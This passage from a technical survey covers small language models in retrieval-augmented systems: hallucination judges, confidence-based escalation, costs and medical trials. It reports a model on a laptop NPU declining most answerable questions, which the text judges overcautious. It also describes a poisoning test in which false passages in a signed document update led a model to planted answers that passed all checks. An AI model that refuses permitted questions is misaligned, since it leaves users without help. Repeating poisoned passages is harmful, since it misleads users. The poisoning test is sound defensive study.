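A fine-tuned judge is a model trained on documents paired with supported and unsupported claims. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives as examples MiniCheck, which judges whether a document supports a claim, and LettuceDetect, which marks unsupported tokens. The paper follows detection with a repair stage, an alternative to passing the answer to a larger model. For the technician, a repair could delete the advice about oil and keep the torque.

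HalluGuard, the 4-billion-parameter judge that Bergeron and colleagues built from Qwen3 4B, reads a document and a claim, reasons about them, and gives a verdict with a justification that cites the document. They made its training data in four steps:

1. They took 250,000 English web pages, filtered them down to 86,024, and had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite each one in one of 18 styles.
2. The same model wrote one claim per document. Half of the claims were supported, a quarter contradicted the document and a quarter added something to it.
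3. Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B each judged every claim and justified the verdict. Bergeron and colleagues marked the larger model's response as the preferred one.
4. They removed examples in which the larger model's verdict was wrong, then kept only those in which two other models both preferred its response. This left 75,360 examples.

The training made the preferred responses more probable and the rejected ones less probable. Training on the preferred responses alone gave a balanced accuracy of 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

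The table shows balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, the set of 11 human-labelled collections described earlier, which includes claims from RAGTruth. The version of HalluGuard that Bergeron and colleagues published in July 2026, in the *Findings* of the computational linguistics conference ACL, scores slightly higher than the one in their 2025 preprint.

| Judge | Parameters | RAGTruth | All 11 collections |
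|---|---|---|---|
| HalluGuard (published) | 4 billion | 84.4% | 77.1% |
| HalluGuard (preprint) | 4 billion | 84.0% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 4 billion | 83.7% | 73.8% |
| MiniCheck | 7 billion | 84.0% | 77.4% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 8 billion | 82.2% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 85.9% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o | not published | 84.3% | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not published | 86.1% | 77.2% |

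A small judge can therefore match large models from 2024 at this task, but the table includes no large model from 2026. On RAGTruth, reasoning matters more than the special training. The preprint version of the judge beat plain Qwen3 4B by only 0.3 points, but its score fell by 21.8 points when Bergeron and colleagues switched off its reasoning. Writing out this reasoning for every claim makes the judge slower.

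On RAGTruth, the preprint version caught 984 of 1,266 unsupported claims (78%) and wrongly flagged 1,396 of 15,045 supported ones (9%). These rates are close to those in the worked example, but they apply to single claims. If an answer makes five supported claims and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.907⁵, or 39%. A system that escalates an answer whenever one claim fails would therefore send many good long answers to the larger model. Keeping answers short reduces these false alarms and also helps the small model stay accurate. HalluGuard was trained and tested only in English.

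### The small model's own confidence

A confidence score needs no second model, and the simplest way to get one is to ask the model that gave the answer. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on school science questions and on questions that invite common misconceptions. The models answered without any documents and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The median confidence was between 80 and 100 for every model on both tests, even where only a quarter of the answers were right. The AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, and models under 2 billion parameters were near 0.5.

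Rescaling can make a stated confidence of 80 correspond to 80% accuracy, but it cannot raise the AUROC because it keeps the answers in the same order. Shen also looked for a confidence threshold above which the error rate would stay below 20%, with 95% certainty. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had such a threshold, all with Qwen2.5 7B or 14B, and none had one for an error rate of 10%. For two of the three, more than 93% of the answers scored above the threshold, so those models qualified because they were accurate on that test rather than because they could pick out their errors.

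Token probabilities give a better signal. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, asked each model whether its own answer was correct and computed

confidence = *p*(yes) / (*p*(yes) + *p*(no))

from the probabilities of the two reply tokens. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the confidence is 0.75. With this method, Ministral 3 3B had AUROCs of 0.57, 0.67 and 0.65 on three sets of questions, and GPT-4.1 had 0.71, 0.62 and 0.64. The small model was right far less often (20% to 36% of the time, against 42% to 65%) but ranked its answers about as well. Methods that sampled four answers and compared them raised its best AUROCs to between 0.62 and 0.74. Those figures are flattering, because they pick the best of nine methods after the test. These questions also came without documents.

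An AUROC of 0.65 is weak for deciding which answers to pass to a larger model. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80 of the 100 unsupported answers in the worked example would mean also rejecting about 62% of the supported ones. The system would then pass on about 635 questions instead of 170, and the cost would be 13.7 units instead of 4.4.

The search engine's scores are of little help in judging answers to questions on topics the documents cover. In the Raspberry Pi test, the similarity between the question and the best passage separated answerable questions from those about other subjects almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97. For unanswerable questions on covered topics, the AUROC fell to 0.68. *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) tested whether such scores predict that a 27-billion-parameter model will answer correctly from the retrieved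 documents, and found average AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.57. A system can therefore reasonably use a low score to report that the manual does not cover the subject, but it should not trust an answer because the score is high.

A model can also be confident when the evidence is incomplete. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) describes a retrieval system that escalated any answer with confidence below 0.65. Asked when a certain university was founded, the model answered 1876 with 0.91 confidence, so the system did not escalate the question. The passages named the university but didn't give the year, which was 1904. The system did escalate a question about a capital city because the model had hedged, but the more elaborate search returned the same answer, Paris. Only 56% of the system's escalations were useful.

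### Savings in experiments

Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested escalation on multiple-choice questions about a supplied passage. Their small models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and their larger ones, from the same families, had 3 to 4 billion. Each model answered 900 questions in each of English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The researchers measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options.

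| Family | Small model | Larger model | AUROC for errors the larger model corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 48.7% | 74.5% | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 | 39.0% | 71.6% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 | 36.9% | 63.5% | 0.57 |

Choosing which questions to escalate added little to the benefit of using the larger model often. Escalating a random half of the questions gains 13 to 16 points here, which is half the gap between the models. Escalating the half with the least confident answers added only another 1.4 to 4.7 points, so the system would still be roughly 8 to 15 points less accurate than the larger model on its own. On knowledge questions without a passage, confidence was no better than chance at finding the errors that the larger model would correct (0.51).

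A single confidence threshold can also lead to unequal treatment of users. Across the tests, the share of questions passed to the larger model differed by up to 30 percentage points between languages. Setting a separate threshold for each language removed the difference with little loss of accuracy.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) applies escalation to the checking itself. It compares Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Jev cost 187 times less and had almost the same balanced accuracy (73.3% against 73.8%). But it accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%, and this difference matters more in a checker than the similar balanced accuracy.

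When Jev passed its least confident verdicts, about a third of the total, to Astra, balanced accuracy was 74.1% at a third of Astra's cost. The combined system still accepted 19.2% of the unsupported claims. Choosing the same number of claims at random worked as well as choosing them by confidence, and it worked nearly as well for Hossen and colleagues. Comparing a cascade only with its large model can therefore make the confidence score look more useful than it is, so tests of a cascade should also include random escalation.

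Larger savings are possible where the confidence score works. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) reports a cascade of two Claude models for scoring educational assessments. The cascade agreed with the reference scores as well as the larger model did, at 76% lower cost and with 61% less delay. The task involved no retrieval, and the smaller model, Claude Haiku, was unusually accurate in stating its confidence. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that the first model's ability to check its own answers can matter more than its accuracy. Of three large models tried in the first position, Llama 3.1 405B made the best cascade, although it did poorly alone.

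The system can also keep the small model and search again. *RASER* (2026) compared one-shot retrieval with repeated retrieval on multi-hop questions and found that small and medium-sized models gained from the extra searches, while larger ones gained little. One explanation in the paper is that larger models rely less on the retrieved text. If a small model has found the valve but not its torque, a second search is a sensible step before calling a larger model.

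### Choosing the model in advance

Routing picks the model before any answer exists. The program looks at the question, and perhaps at the passages, and sends it to either the small or the large model. Its cost is

cost = (1 − share sent to the large model) × small-model cost + share sent × large-model cost

With 17% of the questions going to the large model, routing costs 0.83 × 1 + 0.17 × 20 = 4.2 units, slightly less than the 4.4 for escalation. The saving is small because the skipped small-model answers cost only 1 unit each. Routing mainly saves time, since no user waits for a draft, a check and then another answer. But the router has to predict an error without seeing the answer.

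Small models are poor at predicting their own success. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of command-line tasks, each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. On one set of tasks, Qwen3.5 9B overestimated its success rate by 38 percentage points, another 9-billion-parameter model by 22, and the larger GLM-5.2 by 13. Size alone does not explain such errors, since *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found both Qwen3.5 9B and the much larger Llama 4 Maverick overconfident in most test conditions.

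A separate router avoids relying on the model's forecast. *RAGRouter* (2025) trains one that takes the retrieved documents into account, because a document can make it easy for a model to answer a question it otherwise could not. This router did better than routers that ignore the documents. For the technician's system, a few fixed rules may be enough, such as sending every question that needs two pages or a table to the larger model, since small models are weakest on those questions.

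### Errors that pass every check

The worked example assumes that the larger model can correct most of the small one's errors. In the test of Jev and Astra, however, Jev misjudged 100 of the 495 claims, and Astra misjudged 66 of those. Even a perfect choice of claims to escalate would have corrected only 34 of Jev's errors. If the two models' errors had been independent, they would have shared about 22. Some of the shared errors may come from doubtful human labels, but models also tend to fail on the same difficult texts. A checker from the same family as the answering model, or trained on its output, could share even more of its mistakes.

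Checking an answer against the retrieved passages cannot catch an error in the passages themselves. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis took 30 questions that the 3B model had answered correctly and added five false passages for each one to a document update with a valid digital signature. The model then answered none of the 30 correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, and 13 of those answers passed the similarity threshold, the word match and the entailment check. Setiawan found that an entailment check also fails when the model's memory matches the false passage. Passing the question to a larger model would not help with an outdated torque value, because the larger model does not have the correct value either.

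### What leaves the device

Passing doubtful questions to a cloud model gives up part of the privacy that led many owners to choose a small model. *As We May Search* (2026) points out that questions reveal what a user intends and that retrieved passages reveal what is in the collection. In the worked example, 170 questions leave the device with five passages each, up to 850 passages from the manual in all, although many would be repeats. Encrypting the connection doesn't hide the text from the provider, which has to read it to answer.

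*SWARM-LLM* (2026) describes a system that screens prompts for sensitive content before sending anything to the cloud. It chooses between the device's own answer, a consensus of small models on neighbouring devices, and a cloud model. The screening can make mistakes, so an owner with confidential documents may prefer to run the larger model on a company server or pass doubtful questions only to colleagues. Without a network connection, the technician may be the only person available, so the system can withhold its doubtful answer and show the page on DV-14 instead.

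## Memory, time, energy and money

The escalation example assigned a cost of 1 unit to a small model's answer and 20 to a larger model's. In practice, an answer takes memory, time, electricity and money, in proportions that depend on where the model runs. The standard question in this section has a 4,000-token prompt, enough for the instructions and five passages of about 750 tokens each, and a 200-token answer.

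### Memory

The parameters take up

memory = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

At 4 bits, 1.7 billion parameters need 0.85 GB, plus some overhead.

A second store grows with the prompt. When a model writes a token, its attention layers look back at the earlier ones. To avoid processing those again, each layer saves two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and divides each list among several "heads". Engineers call this store the key-value cache. Its size is

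cache = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention layers with 8 key-value heads each. For every token, each head stores a 128-number key and a 128-number value, usually at 2 bytes per number, so the key-value cache takes 131,072 bytes per token. The standard question needs 0.55 GB of cache. A full window of 128,000 tokens needs 16.8 GB, more than four times the size of the parameters at 4 bits.

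Some newer models keep a smaller cache. In LFM3-1.7B, from Liquid AI, only 6 of the 24 layers attend to the whole prompt. Five attend to at most the last 256 tokens, and the other 13 combine each token with a few neighbours. On long prompts, the cache therefore grows about a quarter as fast as it would if all 24 layers attended to the whole prompt.

A working system needs more memory than these two stores take up. Jiang and colleagues measured how much memory their phone system, SmartRAG, used while answering questions. It used 4.1 GB with Qwen3 1.7B at 6 bits, whose parameters take about 1.3 GB, and 6.5 to 6.8 GB with Qwen3 4B, whose parameters take about 3 GB. The test phones had 16 GB. On a phone with 8 GB, the larger version would leave only 1.2 to 1.5 GB for the operating system and other apps.

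### Time

The time for an answer, apart from the search, is

time = prompt tokens / reading speed + answer tokens / writing speed

Reading the prompt, or prefill, is faster per token than writing, because the model can process many prompt tokens at once. It writes one token at a time and has to fetch all its parameters from memory for each one. Writing speed therefore cannot exceed the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the parameters. In *From Retrieved Context to Runtime Control*, Feric, Taherin and colleagues (2026) used a Jetson AGX Thor, a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar devices, whose memory delivers 273 GB per second. An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits can write at most 17 tokens per second on it. At 4 bits the limit rises to 68, so quantization saves time as well as memory.

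In *Energy-Efficient On-Device RAG on a Mobile NPU*, Cheng and Lai (2026) measured both speeds on a Dell XPS 13 laptop with a Snapdragon X Elite chip. They ran Qwen3 4B on each of the chip's three processors: the general-purpose processor (CPU), the built-in graphics processor (GPU) and the neural processing unit (NPU), which specializes in the matrix arithmetic such models use. The figures are averages over 120 questions with Wikipedia passages.

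| | NPU | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading speed (tokens per second) | 787 | 43 | 25 |
| Writing speed (tokens per second) | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| Reading time | 1.3 s | 24.8 s | 42.2 s |
| Total time, including 3.1 s for search | 9.5 s | 38.0 s | 63.6 s |
| Energy per question | 315 J | 1,251 J | 2,051 J |

Judging by the reading times and speeds, the prompts held only about 1,000 tokens, yet reading them took 65% of the total time on the CPU. At these speeds, the CPU would need 92 seconds to read the standard prompt and 24 seconds to write the answer. Without the retrieved passages, the prompt would be 100 tokens long and take 2 seconds to read, so retrieval accounts for nearly all of the reading time and more than three quarters of the total time.

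Reading the prompt takes longer than writing the answer when the ratio of their lengths is greater than the ratio of reading speed to writing speed. The standard prompt is 20 times as long as its answer. The CPU reads about 5 times as fast as it writes, so it spends most of its time reading. The NPU reads 55 times as fast as it writes and would need 5 seconds to read the prompt and 14 to write the answer. However, the NPU version of the model has a fixed window of 4,096 tokens, which is slightly too small for the standard question.

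Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern on phones. On a OnePlus 15 running Qwen3 1.7B, planning the search took about 9 seconds. The typical wait for the first word of the answer was then 36.9 seconds, and writing the answer took another 8.6 seconds, for a total of nearly a minute. They had set the phone to a low power level for stable long-term use, so a faster setting is possible. The 4B model also ran, but they judged it too slow for interactive use.

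Better software can shorten these waits. Phone NPUs run computations in fixed shapes. In *Accelerating Mobile Language Model via Speculative Decoding and NPU-Coordinated Execution*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that switching from the shape for reading to the shape for writing took up 29% of the writing phase. Their program makes the switch piece by piece while the model is still reading. Because answers often repeat the retrieved passages, it also guesses the next several words from them, and the model checks all the guesses in one step. On three phones, with models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, answers arrived 1.06 to 3.81 times as fast, though a user would not notice the smallest speedup.

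Model size doesn't predict waiting time well. Baturova and colleagues timed quantized models on a computer without a graphics card, using 50 of their Russian questions.

| Model | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.5 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 70.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 115.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 205.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 339.3 |

The plain version of Qwen3 4B took nearly three times as long as the Instruct version, although they are the same size. This is probably because the plain version, like Qwen3 8B, reasons at length before it answers, while the Instruct version answers directly. Answer length may also explain why Qwen2.5 1.5B was slower than the 3B model. Baturova and colleagues chose Qwen3 4B Instruct for their product. Qwen3 8B scored only 0.01 higher for correctness and kept users waiting more than five and a half minutes.

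### Energy

In the laptop test, the whole machine drew about 33 watts whichever processor ran the model, so the energy per question depended almost entirely on how long each question took. A 55-watt-hour (198,000-joule) laptop battery would be enough for about 630 questions on the NPU, 160 on the CPU and 97 on the GPU. The GPU came last because it is small compared with the chip's 12 CPU cores, and a laptop with a separate graphics card would give a different ranking.

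Building the index also takes energy. Cheng and Lai indexed ten annual company reports, about 2 million tokens of text, in 12 minutes on the NPU and 94 minutes on the CPU. The CPU run used as much energy as answering 193 questions. That hardly matters for a manual that changes twice a year, but a mailbox or news archive needs more indexing with every batch of new text. The program can wait to do this until the device is charging.

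Despite its savings, the NPU has a fixed window, so Cheng and Lai gave the model at most seven passages of 1,000 characters there, against ten of 2,500 on the CPU. This made no clear difference on the Wikipedia questions, where GPT-4.1 rated 92.5% of the NPU's answers and 87.5% of the CPU's as correct. On 120 abbreviated questions about the company reports, however, the model gave substantive answers to 9.2% on the NPU and 44.2% on the CPU. It probably refused some questions it could have answered, since all of them concerned companies in the index, although Cheng and Lai describe the refusals as desirable caution. The slower CPU system may therefore be more useful for long documents.

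Search takes a larger share of a system's time and energy when the model is smaller. Feric and colleagues found that with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, generating the answer took about 90% of the time and 91% of the GPU energy. With Llama 3.2 1B, search took 33% of the time and 39% of the GPU energy. Shortening the prompts reduces only the energy used for generation, so it can save a smaller share of the total when the model is tiny.

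### Quantization and answer quality

Quantization can make answers worse. *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* (2026) cites evidence that even rounding parameters to 8 bits lowers performance by 8% to 10% on tasks that depend on a model's knowledge, and warns that the loss grows with the length of the context. Lost knowledge matters less when a system answers from retrieved passages, because the passages supply the facts. But they also lengthen the prompt, which would increase the loss.

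Quantized models can answer well from short texts. Qwen3 4B Instruct, quantized to 5 bits, came close to GPT-5-mini in the Russian test, and the CPU version of Qwen3 4B in the laptop test ran at 4 bits. But Baturova and colleagues ran each model at a single precision, and Cheng and Lai had no full-precision version to compare with, so neither test measured how much quantization reduced the quality of the answers. Feric and colleagues ran all their models at 16 bits and list the effect of 4-bit quantization as an open question.

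The owner of a maintenance system can test whether a model makes fewer errors at 8 bits than at 4 on a particular manual by asking it the same few hundred questions at each setting and counting the wrong torques and part numbers. For Qwen3 4B, moving from 4 to 8 bits would take about 2 GB more memory and halve the limit on writing speed.

### Compressing the passages

Since reading dominates the wait on many devices, a natural remedy is to shorten the passages first. A prompt compressor deletes the words or sentences that seem least useful. LLMLingua-2, the one most of these studies use, is a small classifier that decides for each token whether to keep it. Compression saves time only if

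compressor time < tokens removed / reading speed

Removing half of the standard prompt would save 46 seconds on the laptop's CPU, which leaves plenty of time to run a compressor, but only 2.5 seconds on the NPU. The compressor runs on the same hardware, so it is also slower on a slow device.

Vabbilisetty, Boddepalli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static RAG*, tested at what prompt lengths compression saves time on an Nvidia T4, an older graphics card with 16 GB that many cloud providers rent out. They ran Llama 3 8B at 4 bits with LLMLingua-2, which removed half of the text. Below 1,500 words, starting the compressor took more time than compression saved. At 3,100 words, about the length of the standard prompt, compression took 1.33 seconds and cut the model's time from 9.27 to 7.29 seconds, a net gain of only 7%. Above about 4,332 words, the compressor again took more time than it saved.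 For those longer texts, they used BM25 to pick out the most relevant sentences, which took about 3 milliseconds.

The upper limit is uncertain. Vabbilisetty and colleagues assume that the time saved grows in proportion to the length of the text, yet they report the same saving, 1.98 seconds, at 3,100 and 4,332 words. If the saving did grow in proportion from 3,100 words, the limit would be near 13,000 words. They fitted the limit to only 21 long documents and expect it to differ on other cards. The short-text result is easier to trust, because the fixed time needed to start a compressor must exceed the time saved when a text is short enough.

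Memory was the more serious problem on this card. Sending the full text crashed the system on 65% of the documents, and always compressing crashed it on 18.3%. Vabbilisetty and colleagues blame a full key-value cache for the first set of crashes. But by the formula above, the 3.5 GB they reserved for the cache would hold about 27,000 tokens, so another limit, such as the model's window of 8,192 tokens, may have contributed. The compressor itself took up 2.5 GB. In *RAGMark* (2026), compression left peak graphics memory unchanged at 25.5 GB, because the compressor used the space that the shorter prompt had freed. Some compressors need more than the 8 to 16 GB on consumer devices, according to *Less Is More*, a prompt-compression paper that shares its title with the phone-app study.

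Energy follows a similar rule. Feric and colleagues found that keeping 90% of the text with LLMLingua-2 raised net GPU energy by 1% to 13%, because the compressor took 130 to 310 milliseconds per question and removed little. Keeping 30% saved time and energy, and the savings were greater with a larger model and more passages.

| Model and passages | Time saved, keeping 30% | GPU energy saved, keeping 30% |
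|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 5 passages | 8.5% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 10 passages | 15.6% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 5 passages | 25.2% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 10 passages | 32.6% | 53.2% |

Answer quality stayed about the same down to 30% and fell by 4 to 10 points at 15%. But each setting had only 100 questions, so differences of up to 5 points could be chance. *Compression Beyond the Uncompressed* (2026) reports a larger loss. Mistral 7B answered 70.5% of questions correctly with five full passages and 59.5% after LLMLingua-2 cut them to a quarter of their length.

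Lighter or better-trained compressors save more time. *EffComp* (2026), which drops whole sentences, reduced the total time for Gemma 2 9B by up to 53%. Three quarters of EffComp's computation is reranking, which many systems do anyway. Compression is also more likely to save time on long prompts. In *PoC* (2026), a model needed 5.3 seconds to read 32,768 tokens, and the compressor needed about 29 milliseconds for every 512 tokens. Compressing the 64 pieces one after another would take 1.9 seconds, so compression would have to cut the reading time by more than 35% to save any time overall.

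A compressor can also delete what a technician needs. Vabbilisetty and colleagues found that LLMLingua-2 damaged formulas by removing their operators. A compressor that dropped "not" from a warning would reverse its meaning. *Lost in Compression*, a test in ten languages, found much larger losses outside English. When long texts were strongly compressed, the passages were no more useful than no passages in three of five other languages, although multilingual compressors closed most of the gap. For a manual full of values and part numbers, retrieving fewer, better passages is a safer way to shorten the prompt.

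### One model for search, compression and answering

A typical system loads an embedding model, perhaps a reranker and a compressor, and the language model that answers. Killingback, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a single model to do all of this. They built one version from SmolLM2, with 135 million parameters, and one from Gemma 3, with 1 billion. It works in four steps:

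1. During indexing, the model reads each passage of about 100 words and turns it into a few vectors, 32 for the smaller version and 16 for the larger.
2. It turns the question into vectors in the same way.
3. For each question vector, the program finds the passage vector that gives the highest product with it, then averages these highest products to score the passage.
4. The model receives the vectors of the best passage in place of its text, after a small conversion, and writes the answer.

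Most of the reading therefore happens before anyone asks a question, for instance while the phone is charging. On Natural Questions, the Gemma version got 36.1% of answers exactly right from 16 vectors. A conventional system with a strong search model needed 224 tokens of text to match it. On TriviaQA, the unified model scored 54.0%, and the conventional system needed 128 tokens to match it.

The index takes 0.74 GB for 10,000 passages, about half the 1.48 GB needed by one that keeps separate vectors for search and compression. A plain embedding index with one vector per passage takes only 0.03 GB, and with 256 tokens of text it gave nearly the same accuracy on Natural Questions, 35.8%. The method therefore uses more disk space to shorten the prompt, which suits a phone with slow prefill and spare storage.

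It suits the technician less well. The model did best with a single passage, so it offers little help with questions that need two pages. It also does not have the original text when it answers, which makes an exact quotation or a value such as "45 N·m" harder to guarantee. Killingback and colleagues tested it only on general-knowledge questions.

### Prices of hosted models

Instead of running a model themselves, users can pay a provider for each token. OpenAI publishes its prices per million tokens. LM Market Cap's *Anthropic API Pricing* gives the prices for the smallest Claude model. The input prices for the other Claude models are derived from what Anthropic charges for text it has already processed and stored. Their output prices are estimated at five times the input price, the ratio in all the other rows.

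| Hosted model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Standard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.0005 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.0005 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | about $10 | $0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | about $20 | $0.02 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | about $40 | $0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $0.05 |

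The most expensive model costs 100 times as much per answer as the cheapest. Prices also change quickly. According to Yotta Labs (2026), on 22 September 2026 OpenAI began charging half as much for Sol and Luna as for the models they replaced. Providers usually bill a model's reasoning as output, so 2,000 tokens of reasoning would triple the cost of a Sol answer to $0.03.

With a hosted model, the passages make up three quarters of the bill for the standard question, so compression can save money too, unless it makes the answers longer. *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* (2026) gives the saving as

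saving = input tokens × input price × (1 − share kept) − output tokens × output price × (growth in answer length − 1)

If a compressor halves the standard prompt and output costs five times as much per token as input, compression saves money until the answer triples in length.

Another way to cut the bill is to have the provider cache the whole manual. Luna's price for cached text is $0.01 per million tokens, so a 100,000-token manual would add $0.001 to each question, or $0.002 if OpenAI's higher rate for long prompts applied. The first question would cost more because storing the text has its own charge. Caching the manual removes the search and its failures, but it sends the entire manual to the provider and relies on the model to read a very long prompt well.

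### Running a server

A company can also rent or buy a server and run the small model itself. The server becomes cheaper than a hosted model above a monthly volume of

break-even volume = (server cost + extra staff cost) / hosted price per answer

Suppose a server with a T4 card costs $0.50 an hour. The company pays for all 720 hours in the month, busy or idle, which comes to $360. Updates and faults take five hours of staff time at $80 an hour, which adds $400. Keeping the index up to date might add $100, for a total of $860. The company would also have to maintain the index with a hosted model, so the comparison excludes that $100 and uses $760.

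The other limit is the card's capacity. Vabbilisetty and colleagues report an average of 7.9 seconds per answer for their full system, which handles one question at a time. At that rate, the card can produce at most about 328,000 answers a month. Their separate figures for short, medium and long texts average 5.6 seconds, which would allow about 460,000.

| Hosted alternative | Price per answer | Break-even volume per month | Share of the card's capacity |
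|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.0005 | 1,520,000 | 463% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.01 | 76,000 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.02 | 38,000 | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.05 | 15,200 | 5% |

Against Luna or Haiku, the server never breaks even in this example. Running around the clock, it would cost $0.0023 per answer, more than four times the hosted price. Even with free staff time, it would need to produce 720,000 answers a month to break even. Handling several questions at once could change this, since a card that answered five times as many would just pass the break-even volume. Vabbilisetty and colleagues did not test that, and they expected memory to become tight at four questions at a time.

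The server looks cheaper than Sol or Astra, but those are much stronger models than Llama 3 8B, so the comparison is fair only if the small model's answers are good enough for the task. If questions arrive only during 176 working hours a month, the card sits idle the rest of the time and can answer at most about 80,000, barely more than the 76,000 it needs to match Sol on cost. Price alone is therefore rarely a good reason to run a small model on a rented server. Confidential documents and unreliable connections are better reasons.

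On a laptop the technician already owns, the electricity for one answer costs about $0.00007 on the CPU, at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, and less on the NPU. The technician's time costs more. If the technician earns $40 an hour and does nothing else during the 38 seconds the CPU takes, each answer costs $0.42 in working time, more than eight times the price of an Astra answer. On the NPU, the wait costs about $0.11.

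### The price of mistakes

All these costs can be small beside the cost of a wrong answer. The expected cost of an answer is

expected cost = cost per answer + error rate × loss per error

As an illustration, suppose a small model costs $0.0005 per answer and gets 8% wrong, and a larger one costs $0.02 and gets 4% wrong. The two cost the same when the loss per error is

(0.02 − 0.0005) / (0.08 − 0.04) = $0.49

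| Loss per error | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.0085 | $0.024 |
| $0.49 | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| $5 | $0.40 | $0.22 |
| $200 | $16.00 | $8.02 |

If a wrong answer costs more than $0.49, the larger model is cheaper overall, even though each of its answers costs 40 times as much. A wrong answer that sends a technician back to the manual for two minutes costs $1.33 at $40 an hour, and one that leads to a stripped bolt costs far more. The small model is cheaper overall where errors cost almost nothing, such as when suggesting which page to open, or where its error rate is close to the larger model's. If the small model's error rate is 5% and the larger model's is 4%, the break-even loss rises to $1.95 per wrong answer.

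Declining to answer belongs in the sum too, because a refusal usually costs less than an error:

expected cost = cost per answer + error rate × loss per error + share declined × cost of a refusal

Suppose an error costs $50 and a refusal $2. If an instruction to abstain cut the small model's errors from 8% to 4% but made it decline 12% of the questions, its expected cost per question would fall from $4.00 to $2.24. The larger model, at 4% errors and no refusals, would cost $2.02. A cautious small model can come close to a larger one in expected cost if its refusals are cheap.

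If each error costs $5, lowering the error rate by one percentage point saves $0.05 per answer, as much as the standard question costs on GPT-6 Astra. The saving is the same whether it comes from a larger model, a better search or a cleaner manual. Reliably distinguishing an 8% error rate from a 4% one takes a test of about 550 questions per model, and a test of 100 would often miss the difference.

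## Trials in medicine, law and other working settings

The harm an error does varies greatly between kinds of work. A wrong page reference wastes two minutes of a technician's time, while a misread guideline can send a patient for the wrong scan. Tests on news and Wikipedia are a poor guide to how often small models make such errors on professional documents, so several teams have tested the models on those documents, some with experts as graders. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and some from law, with much less on teaching, public services and maintenance.

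### Medicine

A small model comes closest to a large one when a guideline contains the answer and the search finds it. *Bridging Clinical Narratives and ACR Appropriateness Guidelines* (2025) describes a system that uses guidelines from the American College of Radiology to decide which scan suits a patient. With the guidelines, MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, matched the reference answer exactly in 75% of the test scenarios, and a system built on GPT-4.1 did so in 81%. Adding the guidelines raised MedGemma's F1 score from 0.33 to 0.83 and GPT-4.1's from 0.49 to 0.88.

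Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, varied the quality of the evidence given to 34 models of 0.5 to 685 billion parameters. The models answered 200 multiple-choice radiology questions from memory, then with ten passages from the online reference Radiopaedia, and then with a short explanation by a clinician who knew the right answer, plus one distracting sentence. A high-risk error was a wrong answer that a radiologist had marked as one that could seriously harm a patient if a doctor acted on it. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy and then the rate of high-risk errors.

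| Model | From memory | Radiopaedia passages | Clinician's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 68.9% / 13.5% | 74.3% / 9.0% | 92.9% / 3.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.1% / 14.0% | 70.1% / 12.5% | 93.4% / 3.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.9% / 8.0% | 84.0% / 5.5% | 93.9% / 1.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 (675B) | 82.9% / 7.5% | 87.4% / 5.0% | 94.9% / 3.5% |

With the clinician's explanation, the two small models scored within two points of a model more than 80 times their size. But the explanations nearly give away the answers. For a question about treating blocked leg arteries, the explanation includes the guideline recommendation of two anti-clotting drugs after a stent, which is almost the same as the correct option. The scores in the last column are therefore higher than any real search would produce. Llama 3 8B did not improve when given passages from an actual search.

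The rates of high-risk errors are rough because experts disagree about what is dangerous. The radiologist marked 33% of all options as high-risk, while a second reader, who was not board-certified, marked 69%. They agreed on only 60% of the options. Comparisons between models are more reliable because the same labels apply to all of them.

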